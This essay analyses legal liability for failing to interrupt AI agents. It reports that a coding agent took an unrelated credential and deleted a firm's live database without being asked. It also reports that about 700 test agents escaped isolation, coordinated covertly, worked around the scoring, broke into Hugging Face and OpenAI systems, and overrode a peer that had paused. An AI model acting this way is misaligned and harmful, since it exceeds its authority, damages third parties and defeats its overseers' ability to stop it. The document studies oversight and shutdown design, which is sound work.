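An agent can do damage before anyone asks it to stop, even if it would stop as soon as it was asked. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage their reservations, payments and customer records.

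### What the agent did

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a login there failed, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

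The agent needed a credential to do this, so it searched for one and found a token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

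On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested. The deletion command, which Crane and Railway both published, is better evidence of what the agent did than this reply, which Crane calls a confession.

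Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that this happened within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains on Railway's behalf that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site. The deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

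Railway could therefore have restored the database all along, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, nobody there had been able to tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Restoring the data could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

### Who could have stopped it, and who accepted blame

| Party | Once the agent had sent the command | Beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Almost nothing | Keep the token away from the agent, use a less powerful one, or keep a recent backup elsewhere |
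| Cursor | Almost nothing | Block destructive commands or hold them until a person approved |
| Railway | Only what its software did automatically | Delay deletions, or require a confirmation that an agent cannot give |
| Anthropic | Cut off the model, which would not have recalled the command | Train the model to ask before taking destructive steps |

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that had failed, and Railway for how it had designed deletions, tokens and backups. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article and said PocketOS had contacted lawyers. He said much less about his own company's choices, though he later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

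Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that could do everything, and to an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did, the deletion was immediate. Railway has since applied the delay to direct requests too. Tom's Hardware concluded that the company appeared to admit some culpability. That is a fair reading, though a company can admit a gap in its product without accepting legal liability for it.

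Crane says every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. If he is right, PocketOS could have limited what the agent could delete, but Railway made that option easy to miss.

Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. A court would want to know, because that setting could have delayed the deletion until someone had read the request.

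### A simple model of reaction time

Suppose a supervisor looks at an agent every T minutes and needs r minutes to understand a problem and stop the agent. Between the first visible sign of trouble and irreversible harm, there are w minutes. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any time between two looks, the supervisor is in time only if the next look comes within w − r minutes. The chance of a timely stop is therefore:

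(w − r) / T, held between 0 and 1

With T = 10, r = 2 and w = 5, the chance is 30%. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured from real supervisors. Looking every five minutes would raise the chance to 60%, and reacting in one minute instead of two would raise it to 40%. If the supervisor recognised the danger only half the time, the original 30% would fall to 15%.

When w is nine seconds, the chance is zero however often the supervisor looks, because the harm is complete before anyone can react. PocketOS's staff could not have prevented the deletion by watching the deletion itself more closely.

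Railway's 48-hour delay would have made w equal to 2,880 minutes, for which the formula gives a chance of 100%. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes, so he could have undone it if the delay had applied.

The length of w also depends on what counts as the first visible sign of trouble. PocketOS's opponents in a lawsuit could argue that the trouble began when the agent started looking for a token, which would make w longer than nine seconds. Crane does not say how long the search took. But a coding agent reads many files during ordinary work, so a supervisor might have watched the search without seeing anything wrong.

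The formula treats harm as all or nothing, which suits a single deletion better than a gradual one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A supervisor who took two minutes to stop it would have saved none of them, but one who took a minute would have saved about 19,000 if the agent worked at a steady pace. In a case like that, a court could hold a careless supervisor's employer liable for the part of the loss that a timely stop would have prevented.

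### Approvals that become routine

An operator can avoid the time limit by making the agent ask before each step. The agent then waits for an answer, so its speed no longer matters. But people stop reading the requests, much as the safety driver in Tempe stopped watching the road. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

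Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they mostly interrupt for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So a higher rate of interruption is not evidence that these users would catch a dangerous command.

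The agent often stops by itself, and 12% of those stops are to request missing credentials or access. The agent at PocketOS had this kind of problem, but it looked for a key instead of asking for one.

Later evidence about approvals is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the company also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped only about 5%.

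An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still misses 11%.

Approval habits could affect who gets the blame. Suppose Firm A's night manager had approved the break-in as the sixtieth request of his shift. The log would record his approval, and the firm might try to blame him. Going by Anthropic's figures, nearly everyone in his position would have approved it too. The firm chose to send him sixty requests, most of them trivial, so a court would have good reason to examine that choice before his approval. People still think about some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the overall plans it proposes,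 compared with 3% of individual actions, so a firm might get better supervision by asking fewer, larger questions.

### Small steps and irreversible ones

An agent can also stray from its instructions without any single step looking wrong. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step might pass inspection, but together they leak confidential data.

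They ran an agent through 40 simulated office and programming tasks and collected 357 records of its work. After each step, they rated the agent on a scale from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data it had seen, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be reversed. They calculated how likely an agent at each level was to commit a violation within the next few steps. In research and communication tasks, even an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps.

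A monitor that used these probabilities caught 36 of the 38 violations in a test set, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. It raised false alarms in four of the 34 harmless cases. A language model that judged each step separately caught about half of the violations and raised more than three times as many false alarms.

The monitor would have been less useful at PocketOS. The estimated risk stayed below 5% at every level in system administration and debugging, the tasks closest to what the agent there was doing. A monitor adjusted to such tasks might have let the agent continue even after it had read the token. The tasks were also simulated. The ratings did not account for what an email contained, so some of the violations may have been harmless.

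A warning of 3.7 steps may not leave a person much time. If each step takes five seconds, the person has less than 20 seconds, well short of the two minutes in the example above. The monitor itself would therefore have to pause the agent and then call someone.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that any agent that runs forever without supervision will eventually commit a violation. This follows largely from their assumption that exposure to sensitive data can never decrease, and they warn that real agents finish their tasks and stop. But longer tasks give rare events more chances to happen. In Anthropic's study of business customers' agents and other uses of its models, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If each action independently carried that chance, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. Most would be as ordinary as emailing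 a customer, but an operator planning a long task should expect some irreversible actions.

### How often someone stops a harmful system

In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the AI system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The others came from companies withdrawing their own products, public agencies, courts, and platforms or cloud providers, few of which could act within nine seconds.

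Someone or something stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Where agentic systems lacked a stop, the gap was usually technical, but most of those systems were vehicles or robots, not software agents like the one at PocketOS.

The data have other weaknesses. They include only reported incidents, so they probably miss most accidents that somebody quietly prevented. The two language models that coded the cases agreed in 80% of them about what had stopped the system, but in only 60% about whether a stop had been feasible. Their judgements of a system's autonomy were even less reliable. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, choosing mainly difficult ones, and changed the coding in five.

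The AI Incident Database also lists the PocketOS deletion, as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Under Perez's rules, a response that comes after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so recovering the data on Sunday would not count as one. The missing delay would probably count as a technical gap.

Perez found no incident in which stopping the agent was impossible even in principle. With enough time to prepare, someone could always have built a stop mechanism or obtained the authority to use it. Whether a person "could have" stopped an agent may therefore depend mainly on how far back a court is willing to look.

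### At which moment should ability be judged?

Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the deletion in the nine seconds it took, so a court that applied the interruption test only to those seconds would clear the company. The answer changes if the court also considers the days before, when PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and Railway could have built in a delay before deletions.

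One advantage of the later moment is that it is easier to identify. It also protects people from being judged in hindsight, when almost every earlier decision can look like a missed opportunity. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. A small company cannot check every detail of every supplier's product.

But people had time to think at the earlier moment, and their decisions then determined what anyone could do on the Friday. Ignoring those decisions would also have the strange result that the faster an agent worked, the fewer people would be responsible for it, because fewer could stop it.

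A railway case from 1916 supports looking further back. In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach*, an electric railcar hit a cart on a level crossing and killed a passenger who had carelessly failed to look out for it. Under the law of the time, his carelessness would normally have defeated the claim unless the company had a later chance to avoid the collision. The railcar's driver saw the cart and tried to stop, but the company had sent the car out with a defective brake. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that the company was liable and could not use the driver's inability to stop as a defence, because the company's own earlier negligence had caused it.

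By the same reasoning, an operator could not use its agent's speed as a complete defence. The operator would not be liable for everything it might have done differently, because the reasoning depends on negligence, such as the company's in sending out the car in *Loach*. A court should therefore ask what each party knew, or should have known, when it could still have changed the outcome.

Railway had some warning, as another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. An employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website. The company clearly knew how to build a delay and thought one worthwhile for human users. In its defence, its documentation disclosed the difference, and Abdelwahab says customers' automated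 programs had long relied on Railway carrying out such requests directly.

Cursor may also have had a warning. Crane says a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. It also had no recent backup that it could restore on its own, even though Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume would delete its backups. A reasonable company might have missed the danger of the token, given how Railway presented it, but keeping every recent copy of its customers' bookings in one place is harder to excuse. If the rental firms sued PocketOS over the disruption that Saturday, the lack of a separate recent backup would probably be the stronger part of their case, though their contracts might limit what they could recover.

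Timing also matters for Firm A and Firm B. If the purchasing agent broke into the distributor's system and cancelled the reservation within seconds, Firm A's stop gave it no more power to prevent the loss that night than Firm B had. It would be better to compare what each firm had done beforehand. Firm A would have an advantage if it had connected its stop to an automatic alarm that could freeze the agent in time. If the stop depended on a manager noticing the break-in, a court would have little reason to treat the two firms differently.

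## Many agents and no single off switch: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agent at PocketOS worked alone and did its damage in nine seconds. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing spent more than two days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That was enough time to stop them, but OpenAI, which could have shut them down, did not know they were attacking anyone, and Hugging Face fought them off without knowing whose agents they were.

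### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model it never intended to release, although some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

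OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their three researchers had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

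Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers found that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless even for this purpose, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

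The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face said the agents also gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What anyone stopped |
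|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the open internet | Nothing, although an internal team notices some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents taking the hacking test | Nothing; the staff on call advise that a stop is not required |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, which has crashed | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
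| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stops the activity on its own systems |
| 19 July | Another alert shows agents inside OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI blocks the test from running at all |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI looks for other uses of the research model and its relatives | OpenAI shuts them down, including one version it finds only on 29 July |

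The decision of 27 June is probably the hardest for OpenAI to defend. Its staff had traced an alert to a particular hacking test and could have ended that test, so even the strictest version of the interruption test would hold the company responsible. But agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so staff may have thought an alert about suspicious network activity meant the test was working as intended.

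OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. That would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, because a reasonable company makes sure such a warning reaches the people who can act on it.

### Who stopped what

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had replaced the affected passwords and keys, tightened the controls on its servers and reported the break-in to the police. The attack had run from a Saturday to a Monday, and the company also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

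The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI came forward on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

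OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion. They may not deserve all the credit, because many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity fell sharply towards the end of the following day. If Hugging Face sued, neither side would gain much from arguing over who ended the attack, though the question could matter more if OpenAI claimed to have limited the damage.

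Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research servers. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used keys left by earlier agents. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed those keys.

OpenAI stopped its agents in stages. The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Early the next day, they ended six programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Nine days after that, the company found and shut down the last known version of the research model's family. OpenAI was still building a tool that could halt every test or every agent of a given type across the company.

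METR found that the agents had developed their own stop signals, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, they waited. Another complained that a rival group had ignored its requests to pause. An agent that recognised the attack as unauthorised also paused, but another then wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. An agent that can halt another still cannot owe damages, so the interruption test has to identify a person or firm instead.

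### Thirty minutes to check an alert

Two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI how it would prevent another such incident. In a reply that Casar (2026) dates to 31 August, OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) explains.

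For now, people decide whether to pause the agents' activity. OpenAI's technical report describes a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, the two periods could last an hour, during which the agents would have exchanged more than 500 messages and files at their average rate between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

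Responding within an hour would not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it might have stopped the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because it is OpenAI's own and the company improved the monitor with hindsight.

The more valuable change applies when staff are unsure. In June, they could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they must pause it unless they can show that nothing is wrong. Had that rule applied on 27 June, staff would probably have had to pause the test, because the alert was genuine. The rule also gives a future claimant a specific standard to cite. A company's internal rule does not settle what the law requires, but OpenAI would find it awkward to explain why ignoring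 its own deadline was reasonable.

Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because it did not include the agents' logs. He also wrote that OpenAI had allowed its tests to continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. That is a little unfair about the 5 July alert, because the company took the affected service offline and restarted the hacking tests two days later. However, it restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing.

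In November, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the attack as entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state's case concerns OpenAI's earlier decisions and what it told the public about them, not whether anyone could have switched the agents off during the attack. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

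An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If other companies have the same problem, that may help show it is difficult to solve, but it also makes it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. California wants court orders, restitution, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to be compensated for its losses.

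### Six places to halt an agent

In the July incident, "turn it off" could have meant several things. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces through which it uses tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The table shows who usually controls each place and what a halt there would not stop.

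| Place | Who usually controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider, or anyone who holds a copy | Commands already sent; ordinary programs the agent has started; agents that use another model |
| Tool interfaces | The firm that runs the tool; the operator that holds the password | Work through other tools, or with other people's passwords |
| The program's server | The operator or its cloud host | Copies on other servers; sub-agents elsewhere |
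| The model's servers | The provider or its cloud host | The same model on other servers; programs that no longer need the model |
| The chips | The data centre's owner; perhaps the manufacturer, if it built in a remote lock | Anything running on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre's owner; the electricity company | Anything in another building |

Hugging Face acted at the tool interfaces by changing its passwords. This protected its data but did not affect the agents' access to other services, where they had used four accounts belonging to other people. OpenAI first targeted the servers on which the agents ran their code. A few days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model, so agents that relied on that model could make no further decisions. Agents running on other models would not have been affected.

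Interrupting an agent at the lower places in the table stops more of its activity but is also more likely to harm outsiders. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop every agent inside it, along with any hospital or bank systems running there. A cloud host or electricity company with only one unconfirmed alert to go on would usually be sensible to refuse.

For the same reason, Perez would not rely on a single place to stop an agent. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop it at each place, and an emergency power for public authorities to order a halt at the infrastructure level. Such a duty would have helped in July if it had required OpenAI to practise using the stops together. The company controlled most of the places where it needed to stop the agents, but it had to discover one by one what they had created and which versions of the model were still running.

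### When an agent passes the work on

An operator can list its own agents, but those agents may bring in others. A purchasing agent might start a sub-agent to compare prices, or ask another firm's agent to find a supplier. Either of those may divide the work again. The first operator sees a single request leave its system and a result come back, and may never learn who did the work.

The July attack shows how quickly this can happen without anybody planning it. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE and a number, decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, according to METR. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work traceable to this agent. OpenAI had given each of these agents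 a separate task and not asked any of them to manage the rest.

All the agents in that hierarchy belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face at least has an obvious company to pursue. Agents that belong to different firms are harder to trace. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the technical standards through which agents communicate can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. They propose a register that links each agent to a person or company, with legal terms that a computer checks before the agent acts.

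This register, like the public one that Abdou proposes for the Emirates, would not establish which of several registered firms should pay. And it would help victims only if firms refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### A chain of three firms

Suppose Firm A, the manufacturer with a working stop, lets its purchasing agent hire other agents. At one in the morning, the agent asks a broker's agent to find 500 components by breakfast. The broker's agent finds none for sale, so at half past one it passes the search to an agent run by a small data company that nobody at Firm A has heard of. At two, the data company's agent breaks into the distributor's system and cancels the stranger's reservation, and the stranger loses $50,000.

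Each firm can stop one part of this:

- Firm A can withdraw its order and freeze its money. The broker's agent will stop searching when it next checks the order, which may be too late.
- The broker can shut down its own agent and cancel the job it gave to the data company. It cannot end the data company's program.
- The data company can end the program that is breaking in. The broker's agent would then receive no answer and might hire somebody else.

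If "could have interrupted" means being able to halt some part of the chain, all three firms are responsible, as are their cloud hosts and the distributor, which could have locked the agent out. In the real attack, this reading would also make Hugging Face responsible, along with every user whose exposed password the agents used, since changing that password would have cut off part of the agents' access. A rule that holds a victim responsible for an attack because it was able to defend itself is clearly wrong.

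If responsibility requires the ability to halt the whole effort, nobody is responsible. Firm A cannot access the data company's program, and the data company cannot stop the broker's agent from looking for another helper. Each firm could truthfully tell the court that it did not control the rest of the chain.

The remaining possibility is to hold responsible whoever could have stopped the particular act that caused the loss. That is the data company, the last firm in the chain. This is the most natural reading, and it is defensible because the data company's agent did break in. But the data company may have no money or insurance, and the broker's agent might have assured it that the distributor had agreed to the change. Firm A and the broker would owe nothing, although Firm A started the search and the broker chose who would carry it out.

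The answer also depends on the time. At 1:15, Firm A could probably have ended everything by cancelling its order. By 1:45, the cancellation would have had to pass through the broker's agent, and by 2:00 only the data company could have acted quickly enough. Firm A became less able to stop the task as it was passed on, even though Firm A had decided to let that happen.

### The victim claims once and the firms divide the loss

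English law, like French law, has joint liability with contribution, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any of several liable parties, who then divide it among themselves. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court can set each party's share at what is just and equitable, given how far that party was responsible for the damage.

Suppose the stranger sues Firm A, the only firm it can identify, and the court finds all three liable. Firm A pays $50,000. If the court later sets the shares at 20% for Firm A, 30% for the broker and 50% for the data company, Firm A recovers $15,000 from the broker and $25,000 from the data company, and ends up paying $10,000.

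If the data company is bankrupt, the stranger has still been paid in full. If the court divides the missing $25,000 between the other two in the same proportions, Firm A ultimately pays $20,000 and the broker $30,000. Many American states have restricted joint liability, so a defendant often pays only its own share. Under such a rule, the stranger would lose the $25,000.

As in the French and European examples, the ability to interrupt can help to set each firm's share. A broker that had seen a warning and could have recalled the job within seconds should bear more than one that could not. A firm should also bear more if it built a system that never passed a cancellation on to the agents further down. The firms, unlike the stranger, have the contracts and records needed to settle such questions.

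But joint liability does not explain why each firm is liable. A company that orders parts from an independent supplier is not normally liable if the supplier steals them. Firm A could likewise say that the data company was the broker's contractor, not its own. The stranger would need a separate ground for the claim against Firm A, such as carelessness in letting its agent hire unknown agents with no limits on what they could do. If the legislature instead made operators strictly liable, it would have to say whether that covered only a firm's own agents or also everyone they hired.

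Firm A might also object that it is unfair to pay first for a company it has never heard of. Contribution claims cost money, and the other firms may be abroad. This is a burden, especially for a small business, and it may justify a cap on the sum or compulsory insurance for every firm in the chain. But Firm A could have restricted its agent to approved partners and required them to pass on any order to stop, while the stranger had no say in the arrangement.

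Responsibility is easier to divide when one organisation tests another's model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which it set the permissions for an agent whose model another company had built. OpenAI, by contrast, was both provider and operator when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not blame anyone else for the permissions. The institute has also recorded GPT-5.6 Sol taking unsanctioned actions that involved real outside accounts and services, according to The Next Web. If a test like the institute's harmed an outsider, the tester would be the first defendant to consider, because it decided what the agent could reach. The tester might recover part of the damages from the model's developer if the developer had concealed a known tendency to attack real systems. If both had agreed to switch off the safeguards and leave the internet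 connected, neither could easily put the whole loss on the other.

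## Does liability for control discourage control? The Prodigy ruling and a comparison of rules

Under the interruption test, Firm B would owe the stranger nothing because it had no way to stop its purchasing agent. That might lead other firms not to install a stop either. American internet law had a similar problem in 1995, when a court ruled that removing offensive messages made an online service more exposed to lawsuits than its rival.

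### Prodigy and CompuServe

Prodigy and CompuServe sold access to their own computer networks, which carried news and message boards. An anonymous user of Prodigy's financial board, Money Talk, called a share offering by the brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "major criminal fraud". Stratton Oakmont, later the subject of *The Wolf of Wall Street* (Quartz, 2026), sued Prodigy for libel.

American libel law holds a newspaper liable for what it prints because it is a publisher, while a bookshop, as a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the court thought CompuServe could no more check every publication it carried for libel than any other distributor could.

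Prodigy exercised more control than CompuServe. It advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software checked every message for offensive language before posting it, and moderators called Board Leaders could remove messages with an "emergency delete function". Prodigy argued that nobody could read 60,000 new messages a day in advance. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, nevertheless ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He reasoned that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to more liability than CompuServe.

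The interruption test assigns responsibility based on the ability to intervene, but Ain ruled against Prodigy because it regularly used that ability. Ain agreed with an earlier decision that did not hold local television stations liable for broadcasting an allegedly libellous CBS report. The stations had a contractual right to cut the report, the equipment to do it and three hours in which to act. They had occasionally censored other programmes, but they had not edited this one.

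For AI agents, that distinction could be worse than the interruption test, because an operator could keep a stop button without becoming liable as long as it generally didn't press it.

CompuServe had also hired an independent company to manage the forum where the libel appeared, including reviewing and deleting its contents. An operator might similarly transfer the power to interrupt its AI agent, and perhaps the liability, to a small contractor with no money. Ain rejected a weaker version of this tactic. Prodigy's contract said that its Board Leaders were not its representatives, but he found that the one on Money Talk was Prodigy's agent because Prodigy directed his work.

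Ain also considered whether his ruling would drive every network to give up control of its message boards. He thought people who feared this were wrong to assume that the market would not pay for control. Prodigy had chosen to moderate partly to attract families, and if those families valued a clean service, they could pay enough to cover the cost of the extra lawsuits.

### Why Congress reversed the ruling

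Congress disagreed and passed section 230 of the Communications Act in early 1996. The committee that settled the final text wrote in its report, reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, that the section was specifically meant to overrule decisions such as the Prodigy ruling, because they made it harder for parents to control what their children saw online. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the section as a member of Congress, writes that under the ruling a platform that enforced rules of civil behaviour automatically exposed itself to "unlimited downside risk" (Cox 2020).

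The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes two protections Congress created. Nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Courts have read the first protection broadly enough to cover decisions to leave material up or take it down. A service can therefore moderate without being treated as a publisher, but it is also largely protected if it does not moderate at all. Cox himself says that some courts have protected platforms that seemed complicit in illegal behaviour.

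The episode is weak evidence of how firms respond to such a rule. One trial judge made the ruling, Stratton Oakmont dropped its lawsuit after Prodigy apologised, and Congress acted within nine months. Networks had little time to abandon moderation even if they wanted to. The episode does show that legislators found the danger plausible enough to change the law.

Copying section 230 for AI agents would be a mistake. If an operator that could stop its agent were immune from liability, the stranger would still have lost $50,000. A person libelled on a message board can at least sue whoever wrote the message, but when an agent breaks into an ordering system, there is no separate human author to sue. Section 230 itself probably would not protect Firm A, because the statute covers information that someone else provided, and the stranger is complaining about a break-in.

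Congress's second protection is a better model. A law could shield an employee or operator who reasonably interrupts an agent from claims over the interruption, such as a supplier's complaint that a false alarm delayed its order. Staff would then have less reason to hesitate before stopping an agent. The operator would still be liable for harm the agent caused.

### Franchisors and the control they give up

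Restaurant chains have faced a similar incentive for decades. A franchisor licenses its brand and methods to independent businesses, and many American courts decide whether the franchisor is liable for an outlet's wrongs by asking how much control it had.

In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), an employee of an Arby's outlet in Wisconsin walked off the job and shot two people. The claimants argued that the outlet had supervised him carelessly and that Arby's, the franchisor, should pay. Wisconsin's highest court held that a franchisor is liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's set standards for its restaurants but left the outlet to supervise its own staff, so it was not liable.

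This narrow question protects franchisors who set ordinary quality standards, so it discourages control less than a general test would. But it still gives a chain a reason to avoid controlling anything likely to lead to injuries, such as security or staffing. Franchisors still cannot simply give up control to avoid liability, because under trademark law a company that licenses its brand without controlling quality can lose its rights in the brand.

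There is only limited evidence that companies give up control where they can. In 2015 the US National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between employers and unions, ruled that a company could count as a joint employer because of control it had reserved but never used. Franchisors' trade groups said chains responded by giving their outlets less help. The groups were campaigning against the ruling, so their account should be read with some caution, although the response they described would be rational.

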